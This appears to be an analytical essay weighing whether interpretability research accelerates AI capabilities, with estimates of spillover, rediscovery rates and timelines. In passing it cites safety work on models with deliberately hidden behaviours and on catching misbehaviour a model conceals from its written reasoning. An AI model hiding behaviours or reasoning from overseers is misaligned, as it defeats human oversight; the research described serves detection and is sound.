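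He argued that most machine-learning experiments give a researcher one or two bits of information at best, because they mainly show whether the model's error went up or down, and that understanding the resulting model could provide orders of magnitude more. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so picking the best of 1,024 designs takes at least ten experiments that return one bit each. If an experiment returned ten bits, a single experiment might be enough. A researcher who could run such experiments could search as fast as ten researchers limited to one bit per experiment.

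But the extra bits have to be relevant to the decision, and Olah's own example shows how hard that is. His team studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found that the neurons that detect curved three-dimensional surfaces all form in one place. This suggested that adding neurons there would help the network recognize such surfaces. Meanwhile, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Olah concluded that trial and error was very hard to beat.

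He also considered neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out designs automatically, a strong competitor. He thought research on checkerboard patterns in generated images was the best candidate so far for a capability success from interpretability. He was struck that it did less to raise benchmark scores than to make models do what people intended. The same is largely true of Goodfire's work on hallucinations.

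Since 2019, AI agents have reduced the time researchers spend on trial and error, but testing an idea on a frontier model has become far more expensive. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* relayed a suggestion that rising costs might push capabilities researchers to look for ideas in interpretability. Trial and error can also run out of easy improvements, as it did for the agent that worked on CIFAR-10. Late in its first phase, the agent tested many changes to the training settings, but few succeeded, and those added almost nothing. Understanding is more valuable at that point if it suggests something the search would have missed.

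The Bitter Lesson, which Lawrence Chan used to explain the poor record, is a separate objection. On this view, interpretability might produce good ideas, but they won't last. Researchers who discover how a network does something may be tempted to build that mechanism into the next one. This can help a small model, but a larger model with more data learns the mechanism by itself, or learns a better one that the built-in version interferes with. Since the most valuable findings are the ones that still work at large scale, this objection applies most strongly to the tail of the distribution.

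In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts replies that an idea from interpretability doesn't have to build human knowledge into the model. He again gives the example of positional encodings, where more computing power alone would not have overcome the original method's limits. This fits Patel and Han's view that the most useful changes to models removed obstacles to scale.

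Goodfire makes a similar reply about training. It says its methods put extra computation into the ordinary training process, and it doesn't want to write networks by hand. In its own version of Olah's argument, an expert's written comment contains far more information than a single reward score, and interpretability could direct each part of the comment to the relevant part of the network. But the company found that the simplest way of doing this, removing the part of a training update that corresponds to an unwanted behaviour, fails because the model learns the behaviour some other way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this. Two of its researchers, speaking on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, agreed that the techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

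These replies explain how an insight from interpretability could remain useful as models are scaled up, but they don't give a reason to think such insights are 10 or 50 times as valuable as those of capabilities researchers. Capabilities researchers also look for ways to remove obstacles, and they too benefit from more informative experiments.

### Acceleration and safety together

According to evhub, Olah accepted that his research probably speeds up capabilities, but he expected the benefits to be larger. He thought the outcome depended mainly on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error can. If they can, AI will advance faster, but developers will also adopt methods that require them to understand what they build, which should make alignment much easier. If they can't, interpretability won't accelerate capabilities this way. It also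 won't provide that safety benefit, but researchers can still use it to check models for problems.

If this argument is right, a large *σ* would probably come with a large safety gain. That makes the possibility of a large *σ* less alarming than it looks in isolation, but it doesn't make *σ* any smaller.

A commenter worried that people might understand AI well enough to make it powerful but not well enough to make it safe. Evhub answered that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque methods were already quite powerful, so a lack of understanding probably wouldn't keep AI weak. On that view, the partly understood system would mostly replace an even less understood one. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that if interpretability led to an architecture that was both more efficient and easier to understand, other people would quickly modify it by trial and error. The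 result might be harder to understand again, in which case the speed-up would outlast the safety benefit.

### Whether spillover grows with understanding

The case for a rising *σ* starts from how little anyone understands current models. Lucius Bushnaq, a contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, argued there that people had found today's architectures mostly through poorly informed guesswork. He saw little sign that these designs were close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. If he is right, someone who knows what the networks are doing could improve them a lot.

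A commenter on the post thought that alignment and capabilities depend on the same knowledge. The commenter pointed out that quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one branch for bombs and another for reactors. Researchers might not learn until years after publication which of their insights helped capabilities more than alignment. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's guess that insights more useful for alignment also tend to be more useful for capabilities.

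In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares doubted in 2023 that the field was close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field became good enough to make a real difference to the danger from AI, researchers would find serious capability improvements first. Olah had expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it accelerated capabilities. Both could be right if modest safety benefits come first, then capability gains, and then the deep understanding that Soares thinks safety requires.

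Since 2023, researchers have made progress on superposition, the problem Hobbhahn and Chan chose as the example for their imagined breakthrough. They noted that a method for separating a network's overlapping concepts would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers. Sparse autoencoders are one such method, and Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company used them to find more than 30 million features in one of its models. This progress has not led to any publicly known reduction in compute close to the tenfold saving Hobbhahn and Chan imagined.

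*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) may offer the more fundamental kind of insight. It argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data.

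In that example, capabilities research helped interpretability. Designers had changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, and the networks became easier to understand as a side effect. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, it may also remove one source of potential spillover, because networks would be less tangled inside and a better design would have less to fix.

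Other parts of this work could help with efficiency. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. A developer who could predict which activations would be weak might avoid computing them. That prediction would be hard to make, and it's unclear whether the finding applies to the leading labs' unpublished architectures.

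OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. OpenAI's interest could reflect hopes for better models, but the company also needs ways to monitor the ones it has.

Olah predicted that safety applications would come first, and so far the published applications of the neuron research are mostly about safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons beat keyword search at detection but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. The paper came out less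 than two months after Cammarata's essay, so it's early to judge Olah's prediction.

The largest teams have moved away from the kind of research Bushnaq and Soares had in mind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Hobbhahn and Chan thought detection methods carried less risk of spillover than foundational insights, so this change probably lowers *σ* for those teams.

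Pressure to be useful could lead interpretability research to contribute more to capabilities. Around 2018, Olah asked leading machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He concluded that if interpretability could provide such steps, it would grow much faster and also help capabilities. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the field by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability. A researcher could meet that standard by making a model either safer or more capable.

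Interpretability seems to have begun to give developers richer feedback on training. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models along with their training data and code, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the capability gains from the same training. This is close to what Olah described in 2019, although Goodfire's aim was to remove a fault. Prasad and colleagues suggest that their feature-based rewards could avoid the cost of an external judge, a saving that capabilities researchers would also want.

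This evidence weakly supports a rising *σ*. Interpretability has become more useful for training models, but the reported gains are mostly in reliability. They came without complete understanding, so the claim that complete understanding would lead to large improvements remains untested.

### What a small chance of a large insight is worth

Suppose interpretability has a 5% chance each year of producing an insight that brings advanced AI 180 days closer. The expected shift is 0.05 × 180, or 9 days a year. No such insight appears in 19 years out of 20, so the spillover looks negligible in a typical year even though the average is not. With *r* at 1/100 and *λ* at 0.5, the speed formula gives 9 days a year when *σ* is about 5, well above the range of 0 to 2 that the record supports.

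The record is too short to rule out a 5% chance per year of such an insight. At that rate, there is a 77% chance of seeing none in five years and a 60% chance of seeing none in ten. The chance of seeing none falls below 5% only after 59 years.

The assumption is easier to judge when the 180 days are converted into a gain in training efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows between 2.8-fold and tenfold a year, a 180-day insight would have to make training about 3.5 to 6.5 times as efficient. The 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and data falls in that range. The tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined would be worth 7 to 11 months of progress.

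The transformer, the better balance and reasoning models all roughly meet this standard. That makes three such insights in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, or 0.3 a year. For interpretability to have a 5% chance of producing one each year, it would have to be responsible for one in six of them. The table below treats each insight as worth exactly 180 days and uses a tail index of 1.2. The last column shows the *σ* that would produce the same number of days in the speed formula.

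| Value of interpretability's findings compared with capabilities findings | Interpretability's share of large insights | Chance per year | Expected days per year | Equivalent *σ* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 14% | 4% | 7 | 4 |
| 12 times | 17% | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| 46 times | 50% | 15% | 27 | 15 |

The 9-day estimate therefore requires interpretability's findings to be about 12 times as valuable as those of capabilities research. Olah's argument about information makes a ratio that high conceivable, but his experience with InceptionV1 and most of what has happened since count against it. A ratio of two or three would be easier to defend and would give between 1 and 2 days a year.

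A large spillover could also build up without any single large insight. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small improvements by their users. The commenter imagined that the tools might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years, and thought this would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models. That averages about 36 days a year, which is four times the expected value of the rare insight and would need a *σ* of about 21. Tools used that widely would leave signs well before five years had passed, so the thin record is better evidence against this scenario than against a rare insight.

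The 180 days should also count only the time the insight saves. If capabilities researchers would have had the same idea 60 days later, the insight brings advanced AI at most 60 days closer, and a 5% yearly chance of it produces an expected speedup of at most 3 days a year.

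## Whether a large field would find the insight anyway

The estimate of 9 days a year for rare interpretability insights assumes that capabilities researchers would never have had those insights themselves. Their field has about 100 times as many people as interpretability, so they would probably have found some of them later. This reduces the spillover by limiting how long an early discovery can keep AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But a large field can also do more with an insight that someone else publishes, which increases the spillover.

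### What remains when the lead ends

Interpretability research might produce an insight worth 180 days of AI progress that capabilities researchers would otherwise have found 60 days later. If developers can use it immediately, AI will be 180 days ahead of where it would have been, but only for those 60 days. How much earlier a given capability arrives depends on how far away it was when the insight was published.

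| Days of ordinary progress needed to reach the capability | Arrival if only the larger field finds the insight | Arrival if interpretability finds it first | Days gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Day 30 | Day 0 | 30 |
| 120 | Day 60 | Day 0 | 60 |
| 210 | Day 60 | Day 30 | 30 |
| 365 | Day 185 | Day 185 | 0 |

A capability a year away arrives on the same day whether or not the insight came early, unless finding it early has some other lasting effect. For example, work that depends on the insight can start 60 days sooner. If that work supplies a tenth of later progress, AI stays about 6 days ahead. If it supplies all later progress, AI stays 60 days ahead, though this lead would also shrink as the field grew.

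An early discovery also frees the researchers who would have searched for the insight to do something else. If 20 people in a field of 10,000 would have spent six months on it, the discovery frees 0.1% of a year's research, which is worth about a fifth of a day with *λ* at 0.5. If 500 people would have spent those six months on it, the saving is about 4.5 days. But people who lose a race often stay with the subject. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams that lost a race partway through a project took 1.4 years longer to complete it than teams that lost after finishing. They tended to add more structures and more analysis, and were more likely to build on the winner's result.

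Finding an insight early can have permanent effects if AI passes a milestone in the time gained. For example, if AI becomes good enough 60 days sooner to attract new investors, their money arrives sooner too. A commenter on *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* thought that unintended capability progress mostly happens indirectly like this, as people see promise in a technique, found companies and launch products, and the competition makes everyone search harder for improvements.

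### How often scientists make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. On this account, even a genius does alone what less talented scientists would eventually have done between them. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes an earlier paper in which Merton wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

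Merton added that a problem's solution may not be inevitable, at least for a while, if too few people work on it. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make a solution likely. The larger field's hundredfold advantage in staff is therefore weak evidence that it would rediscover an insight, unless some of those people are working on the right problem.

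There are many lists of multiple discoveries, but they can't show how common such discoveries are. As *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out, nobody seems to have made a list of discoveries that no one else was close to making. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten to a result was about 2.5% per project.

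Hill and Stein found a similar rate in better data. Structural biologists have to upload a finished protein structure to a shared database before publication, but it stays hidden from competitors for a few months. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had completed the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races, involving 5% of all projects, and about 3% of projects lost a race. Patents overlap much less. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, equivalent to 0.02% of the about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

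If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. New Things Under the Sun doesn't take this too literally, because the annual chance may rise as people learn more about related topics, and because important ideas may differ from ordinary ones. It concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. This conclusion is relevant to the 9-day estimate, which is entirely about big ideas.

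*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives some direct evidence on breakthroughs. It examines 12,564 influential papers that displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new one without the old. It counts papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, separately reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof in 1936 and 1937. Some predecessors had far more successors than Merton's own statistical model predicts, and Li and colleagues take this as support for his view that discoveries are inevitable. But the measure can overcount multiple discoveries, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. Church and Turing used very different methods, and a field that rediscovers an insight may likewise get a version that is harder to use.

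*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a method that searches for closely matching papers. Of 80 matches checked by hand, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, and another 30 were the same people reporting a finding in several papers. Because the method looks for matches, it shows that independent simultaneous discoveries are easy to find, but not what share of all breakthroughs they make up.

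Scientists seem to overestimate the risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them between submission and publication, and the average answer was 27%, nine times the measured rate. An interpretability researcher who feels sure that someone else is about to publish the same finding could be making this mistake.

### Repeated inventions in machine learning

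Several basic parts of neural networks have been invented more than once. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 design features that different research groups invented independently three to five times. Attention, gating, normalisation and positional encoding were each invented five times. When Spiro counted only inventions from different application areas with no authors in common, attention, gating and normalisation still had four each.

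The list leaves out anything invented only once or twice, so it can't show how often the field repeats an invention. And if a second invention came years after the first, the first would still have had a long lead. But positional encodings are among the features that Potts credits to interpretability in the broad sense. If five groups found ways of encoding position, some of them would probably have improved on the original method without studying what transformers had learned from it.

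*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) notes that the architectures that dominated machine learning in the 2010s came out of several labs at nearly the same time, after a long dormant period. This fits Merton's view that discoveries depend on the knowledge and tools available. It also means that an early insight gives nobody a lead if it can't be used until others would have thought of it anyway.

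The discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives an example from interpretability itself, in which two groups independently worked out, at about the same time, how to steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal activity. One group calculated the vector from a pair of examples and the other from many, but their techniques were otherwise much alike.

### From nine days to three

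Rediscovery reduces the 9 days in proportion to the share of insights the larger field would have found anyway before advanced AI arrived. If that share is two in three, only one insight in three changes the date, and the expected gain falls to 3 days a year. The next table shows what this requires if advanced AI is two years away. It ignores rediscoveries that come shortly before advanced AI arrives, which leave part of the gain.

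| Chance per year that the larger field finds the insight | Chance within two years | Expected gain per year of interpretability research (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 5% | 8.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 7.3 |
| 42% | 67% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 91% | 0.8 |

The top row uses the rate from the 1966 survey, which would barely change the estimate. Nobody has measured the rate for large insights in AI. It must be much higher than 2.5% for problems that thousands of people are paid to solve, so two in three is a reasonable guess for an insight into training efficiency, for example. That guess is too high for an insight into a problem that capabilities researchers don't know about.

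The days from the speed formula shouldn't get the same reduction, because a *λ* below 1 already allows for duplicated work. The 3 days are therefore fairer to compare with the formula than the 9 days were. They correspond to a *σ* of about 1.6, which is within the range the record supports.

Other teams would also have found many of the insights that capabilities researchers publish. So rediscovery reduces the number of days by which interpretability speeds up AI progress, but it reduces interpretability's share of that progress only if its insights are easier to rediscover than those of capabilities researchers.

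### What the larger field does with a published finding

In the discussion of H3, the architecture that drew on induction heads, one commenter argued that interpretability research does more harm than good. In the commenter's view, both capabilities and alignment researchers can use an interpretability advance, but capabilities work is easier and has more people, so even an advance that would do more good than harm if the two fields were equal will mostly help capabilities. The commenter thought papers using interpretability for capabilities were far more numerous, and better, than those using it for alignment.

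The more people read a finding, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of seeing a use for it in their own work. If 1,000 capabilities researchers read it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will see a use. If 10 alignment researchers read it, the chance is 5%.

Someone replied that the conclusion doesn't follow from capabilities being easier. A goal can be easy because there are many ways to reach it, and people who can already find a few of them may gain nothing from another. When any way is hard to find, one workable approach could help enormously. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of working and a field needs only one success. A new approach then adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success in a field that has two others, but only 0.4 points in a field that has 30. The person who replied didn't claim that the real fields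 are like this, and acknowledged that alignment might be too hard for most interpretability work to help.

The reply is right about goals that need only one success, but capabilities research mostly isn't like that. Developers can combine different ways of making training more efficient, so a new one is useful even to a field that already has many. The gains overlap, but if an interpretability finding overlapped with existing methods as much as the changes tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did with each other, it would lose only about a third of its value to capabilities researchers (on a logarithmic scale). That is a much smaller loss than the example with 30 approaches suggests.

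When researchers in the larger field pursue an interpretability finding, the field also loses the other work they would have done. Another commenter would welcome capabilities researchers moving into mechanistic interpretability, since it wasn't clear to the commenter that they would advance capabilities more there than in their old jobs.

The commenter who thought interpretability was harmful also argued that exploratory work on how transformers function produces findings anyone can use, and that most of the easy uses are in capabilities. The commenter expected research aimed at understanding a model's values to be more useful for alignment. The objection was that such targeted research is less likely to uncover problems nobody knew about.

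### When publication makes the most difference

Publishing an insight speeds up its use only if capabilities researchers notice and apply the paper sooner than they would have found and applied the insight themselves. If they would have needed 12 months on their own but take 4 months with the paper, they use the insight 8 months sooner. If none of them notices the paper for a year, publication saves them no time. Merton observes that scientists have often published findings that others ignored until someone rediscovered them.

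Capabilities researchers rediscover an insight quickly when they are already working on related problems, as some were with associative recall before anyone described induction heads. Fields that work on different problems can miss each other's discoveries for decades. According to New Things Under the Sun, citations between scientists on opposing sides fell by 85% in the First World War, and the subjects of their papers grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could help with, although Soviet scientists had studied such problems extensively.

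Interpretability and capabilities researchers can read each other's papers, but they ask different questions, so the larger capabilities field might not find an interpretability insight on its own for a long time. It might also be slow to recognize the insight's value after reading it. Publication makes the most difference when capabilities researchers wouldn't have thought of an idea themselves but can see its value as soon as they read it.

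The time it takes to test an idea affects both how soon others would rediscover it and how soon they would adopt it after publication. If an engineer can try it on a small model in an afternoon, it will spread quickly once published, but trial and error would probably have turned it up soon anyway. Even crude changes sometimes help. Spiro collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed a component from a network, and performance improved in 13% of them. (All the improvements were in results that a language model had extracted from papers, and none were in those collected by hand.) If testing an idea requires a training run at frontier scale, few labs can do it, so rediscovery and adoption are both slow. Publication has the largest effect when an idea is hard to find by chance but quick to test.

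When a lab keeps an insight secret, other labs keep searching for it and only the lab's own staff can build on it. The lab's advantage lasts until someone else finds the insight or an employee takes it elsewhere. A lab that is already ahead may reach the next milestone sooner, but one that is a few months behind may only catch up, leaving the most advanced AI no better. Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared findings before journal publication, and most teams that lose a race learn of it unexpectedly, near the end.

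Publication prevents only some of this duplication. When the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%.

### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents can copy a working method much faster than they can develop it separately. *SEIS* (2026) describes agents that improved inference engines, the software that runs finished language models. Several chains of agents worked in parallel, and at set intervals each could read the others' code and reports. One chain needed most of its sessions to get speculative decoding working. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. After one exchange, both of the other chains had it working within one session.

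One of those chains had earlier judged speculative decoding not worth using, but it built the best engine of all once it had the borrowed design. A published method with working code could change a lab's mind in the same way. The chains didn't adopt everything they saw, since the same one tested another suggestion and dropped it. Speculative decoding was already well known, so the experiment shows how quickly agents can spread an existing idea but doesn't test their speed at finding new ones.

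The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the system explored one idea months before human researchers published effectively the same idea, with more depth and better execution, in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, speculated that people and AI had reached similar hypotheses because they drew on the same existing knowledge. Interpretability researchers also study grokking, which is a network's sudden improvement on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. AI agents may therefore rediscover insights in areas where few capabilities researchers work.

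However, a thousand agents don't search as widely as a thousand people if the agents all think alike. Spiro cites a companion study in which three leading language models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77. Agents built on such models might soon find what the literature already suggests but all overlook the same unusual ideas.

For an idea close to existing work, agents would probably speed up both rediscovery and uptake. If both became four times as fast, rediscovery would take 3 months instead of 12 and uptake 1 month instead of 4, so publication would bring the idea into use 2 months sooner rather than 8. For an idea that the agents would overlook, only uptake would get faster, and publication would bring it into use 11 months sooner. The assumption that the larger field would find two insights in three may therefore be too low for ideas that follow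 from published work and too high for unexpected ones, which are usually what people mean when they say a single insight could outweigh the size of a field.

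## What the contribution should be compared with

A few days of spillover a year can look trivial or serious, depending on what we compare it with. People most often compare the growth rates of the two fields, as *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* does in the argument from relative progress.

### Growth in each field

This comparison uses the standard of differential progress, which goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes Bostrom's advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally.

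Suppose there are 1,000 interpretability researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, and ten more people join interpretability. Interpretability research grows by 1%. If the spillover rate *σ* is 0.1, the ten add as much to capabilities as one extra capabilities researcher, so capabilities research grows by 0.001%. Interpretability's percentage growth is 1,000 times as large. This ratio equals 1/(*σr*), where *r* is the number of interpretability researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers. It is still 50 when *σ* is 2, the top of the range that the record supports. The two fields would grow by the same percentage only if *σ* were 100.

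The comparison is exactly right if researchers can do all the remaining safety work in parallel. The outcome then depends on how much of it they finish before advanced AI arrives. The ten newcomers raise that amount by 1% and lower it by at most 0.001% by bringing AI closer, so they help on balance however much work is left.

Bringing AI closer also leaves less time for safety work by people outside interpretability, but this hardly changes the result. With the returns exponent *λ* at 0.5, the speed formula implies that the ten newcomers bring AI closer by less than three minutes for each year they work. Two million people would have to lose those minutes before the lost labour equalled what the ten contribute. With *σ* at 2, it would take 100,000 people, but McAleese counted only about 600 in technical AI safety.

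It is harder to say what each percentage is worth. The ten newcomers would do net harm only if 1% more capabilities research were over 1,000 times as bad as 1% more interpretability research is good. Anyone who thinks interpretability does nothing for safety believes this. A less extreme worry is that the benefit doesn't last. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* described interpretability as an attempt to buy slack, which capabilities researchers then use up by taking what the field has learned about one network and building a larger or more complicated one that people understand less well.

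It can also be unclear which technologies count as protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but may make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own paper recommended promoting superintelligence, partly because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess which technologies are. In a separate discussion of differential progress, a commenter pointed out that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, which leaves researchers free to conclude, as they would like to, that their own work is good.

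The result also depends on where the ten newcomers come from. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wrote in the 2023 discussion that colleagues were publishing many machine-learning papers, and that it would be progress if some of them moved to interpretability, even to topics that also helped capabilities. If all ten come from capabilities research, that field loses ten people and gets back the equivalent of one, so it shrinks by 0.009% and AI arrives about 24 minutes later for each year they work. Recruiting from capabilities research delays AI whenever *σ* is below 1.

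### Work that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares objects to comparing the two kinds of progress at all. People had told him that their research was worthwhile because it produced two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress. He replied that they were usually giving up calendar time, which is scarce, for work that a larger group could do later. His toy model assumes that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

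- 900 person-years can be split into five-year pieces and shared out, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
- The other 100 consist of four chunks of 25 years each. People can work on all four at once, but no number of people can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

If advanced AI is 26 years away, the 25-year chunks of work can be finished with one year to spare. A project that brings AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so those chunks remain unfinished. This is fatal even if the project completed all 900 years of the other work.

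Soares thinks serial work, which takes some minimum amount of time, includes developing a theory of minds and finding the right concepts for thinking about them. He believes fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old framework, replaces those concepts. His clearest example of work that people can divide among themselves is a large group using transparency tools to study an AI's thinking, which sounds much like interpretability. A commenter answered that parts of interpretability may be serial too, such as working out how to interpret transformers at all.

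Another commenter asked Soares for numbers, because almost everything people do has some effect on when AI arrives. The table gives the time shift for the invented fields of 1,000 and 100,000, with *λ* set to 0.5.

| *σ* | Ten interpretability researchers, per year | All 1,000, per year | All 1,000, over 26 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.6 minutes | 4.4 hours | 5 days |
| 1 | 26 minutes | 1.8 days | 47 days |
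| 2 | 53 minutes | 3.6 days | 94 days |

The last column favors Soares because it ignores how a head start shrinks as the field grows. Even so, the whole field would need a *σ* of about 8 to use up the spare year, and about 17 to lose the two years in his example. For the ten newcomers at *σ* = 0.1, the loss over 26 years is a little over an hour.

This is a strong reply to the example, but the one spare year is invented too. Nobody knows how long the serial work will take or when AI will arrive. If the amount of spare time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years, losing 47 days has a 0.6% chance of leaving too little time to finish the serial work. For a loss of an hour or so, the chance is about one in 150,000. No loss of time is certain to be harmless, so Soares could accept every number in the table and still object. If interpretability adds nothing to the serial work, there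 is no benefit to justify even a very small chance of disaster.

Much therefore depends on whether alignment needs decades of serial work. One person who replied to Soares thought a rough craft of alignment might be enough if it always stayed slightly ahead of capabilities, with today's aligned systems helping to align the next ones. In a related discussion, someone else doubted that researchers can get far with alignment before they know what advanced systems will look like. If that doubt is right, some of the serial work can't start until capabilities improve. Soares argues that even if many more people work on alignment once such systems exist, they will have at most a few calendar years.

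He is less worried about theoretical research on how intelligent agents work, though it might also advance capabilities. He thinks its alignment progress is more serial and that capabilities researchers are less likely to rush to use it. But he adds that if unusual research does bring AI closer, it is more likely to bring it much closer, because someone else would probably have had a mainstream idea within a few months or years. Interpretability's rare insights may be unusual in this way, so he would still want researchers to be careful about publishing them.

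### With one or two years left

Many forecasters now expect much less than 26 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

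In Soares's toy model, safety depends on serial work that takes 25 years. Nobody can finish that work in two years, so losing a few days to spillover makes no difference. Safety then requires a much longer delay, or serial work that takes less time than he assumed.

People who favour slowing down disagree about how much time would help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and says even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. If an extra year would reduce risk as much as Amodei believes, and each day of it contributes equally, the whole interpretability field's annual spillover at *σ* = 1 cancels 0.5% of that reduction.

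A short horizon also limits how much time we can lose to spillover. At *σ* = 1, the 47 days over 26 years become about two to four days over one or two years. If AI progress speeds up, each finding also equals fewer days of progress. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attribute most of the acceleration to AI. A 10% efficiency gain that equaled nine days of total progress would equal four and a half if everything moved twice as fast.

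The benefits of interpretability also have less time to arrive. Someone who needs a year of training may contribute nothing to safety before 2028, although they would probably cause little spillover either. The balance gets worse if labs can use a finding faster than safety researchers can. An engineer might test a more efficient design in a few weeks, while a safety team could spend months turning an explanation of deception into a test that works on new models. If a finding takes 18 months to become useful for safety, it has six months to help when two years are left, but no time when only one year is left. An interpretability project that would clearly be worthwhile with many years left could therefore do net harm with only a few, though the harm would still be small.

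Policies that slow down research have much larger effects than spillover from interpretability research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what would happen if companies had to wait before using each new model for research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Between those two points, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay, which would more than cancel a year of spillover from the whole interpretability field at *σ* = 1.

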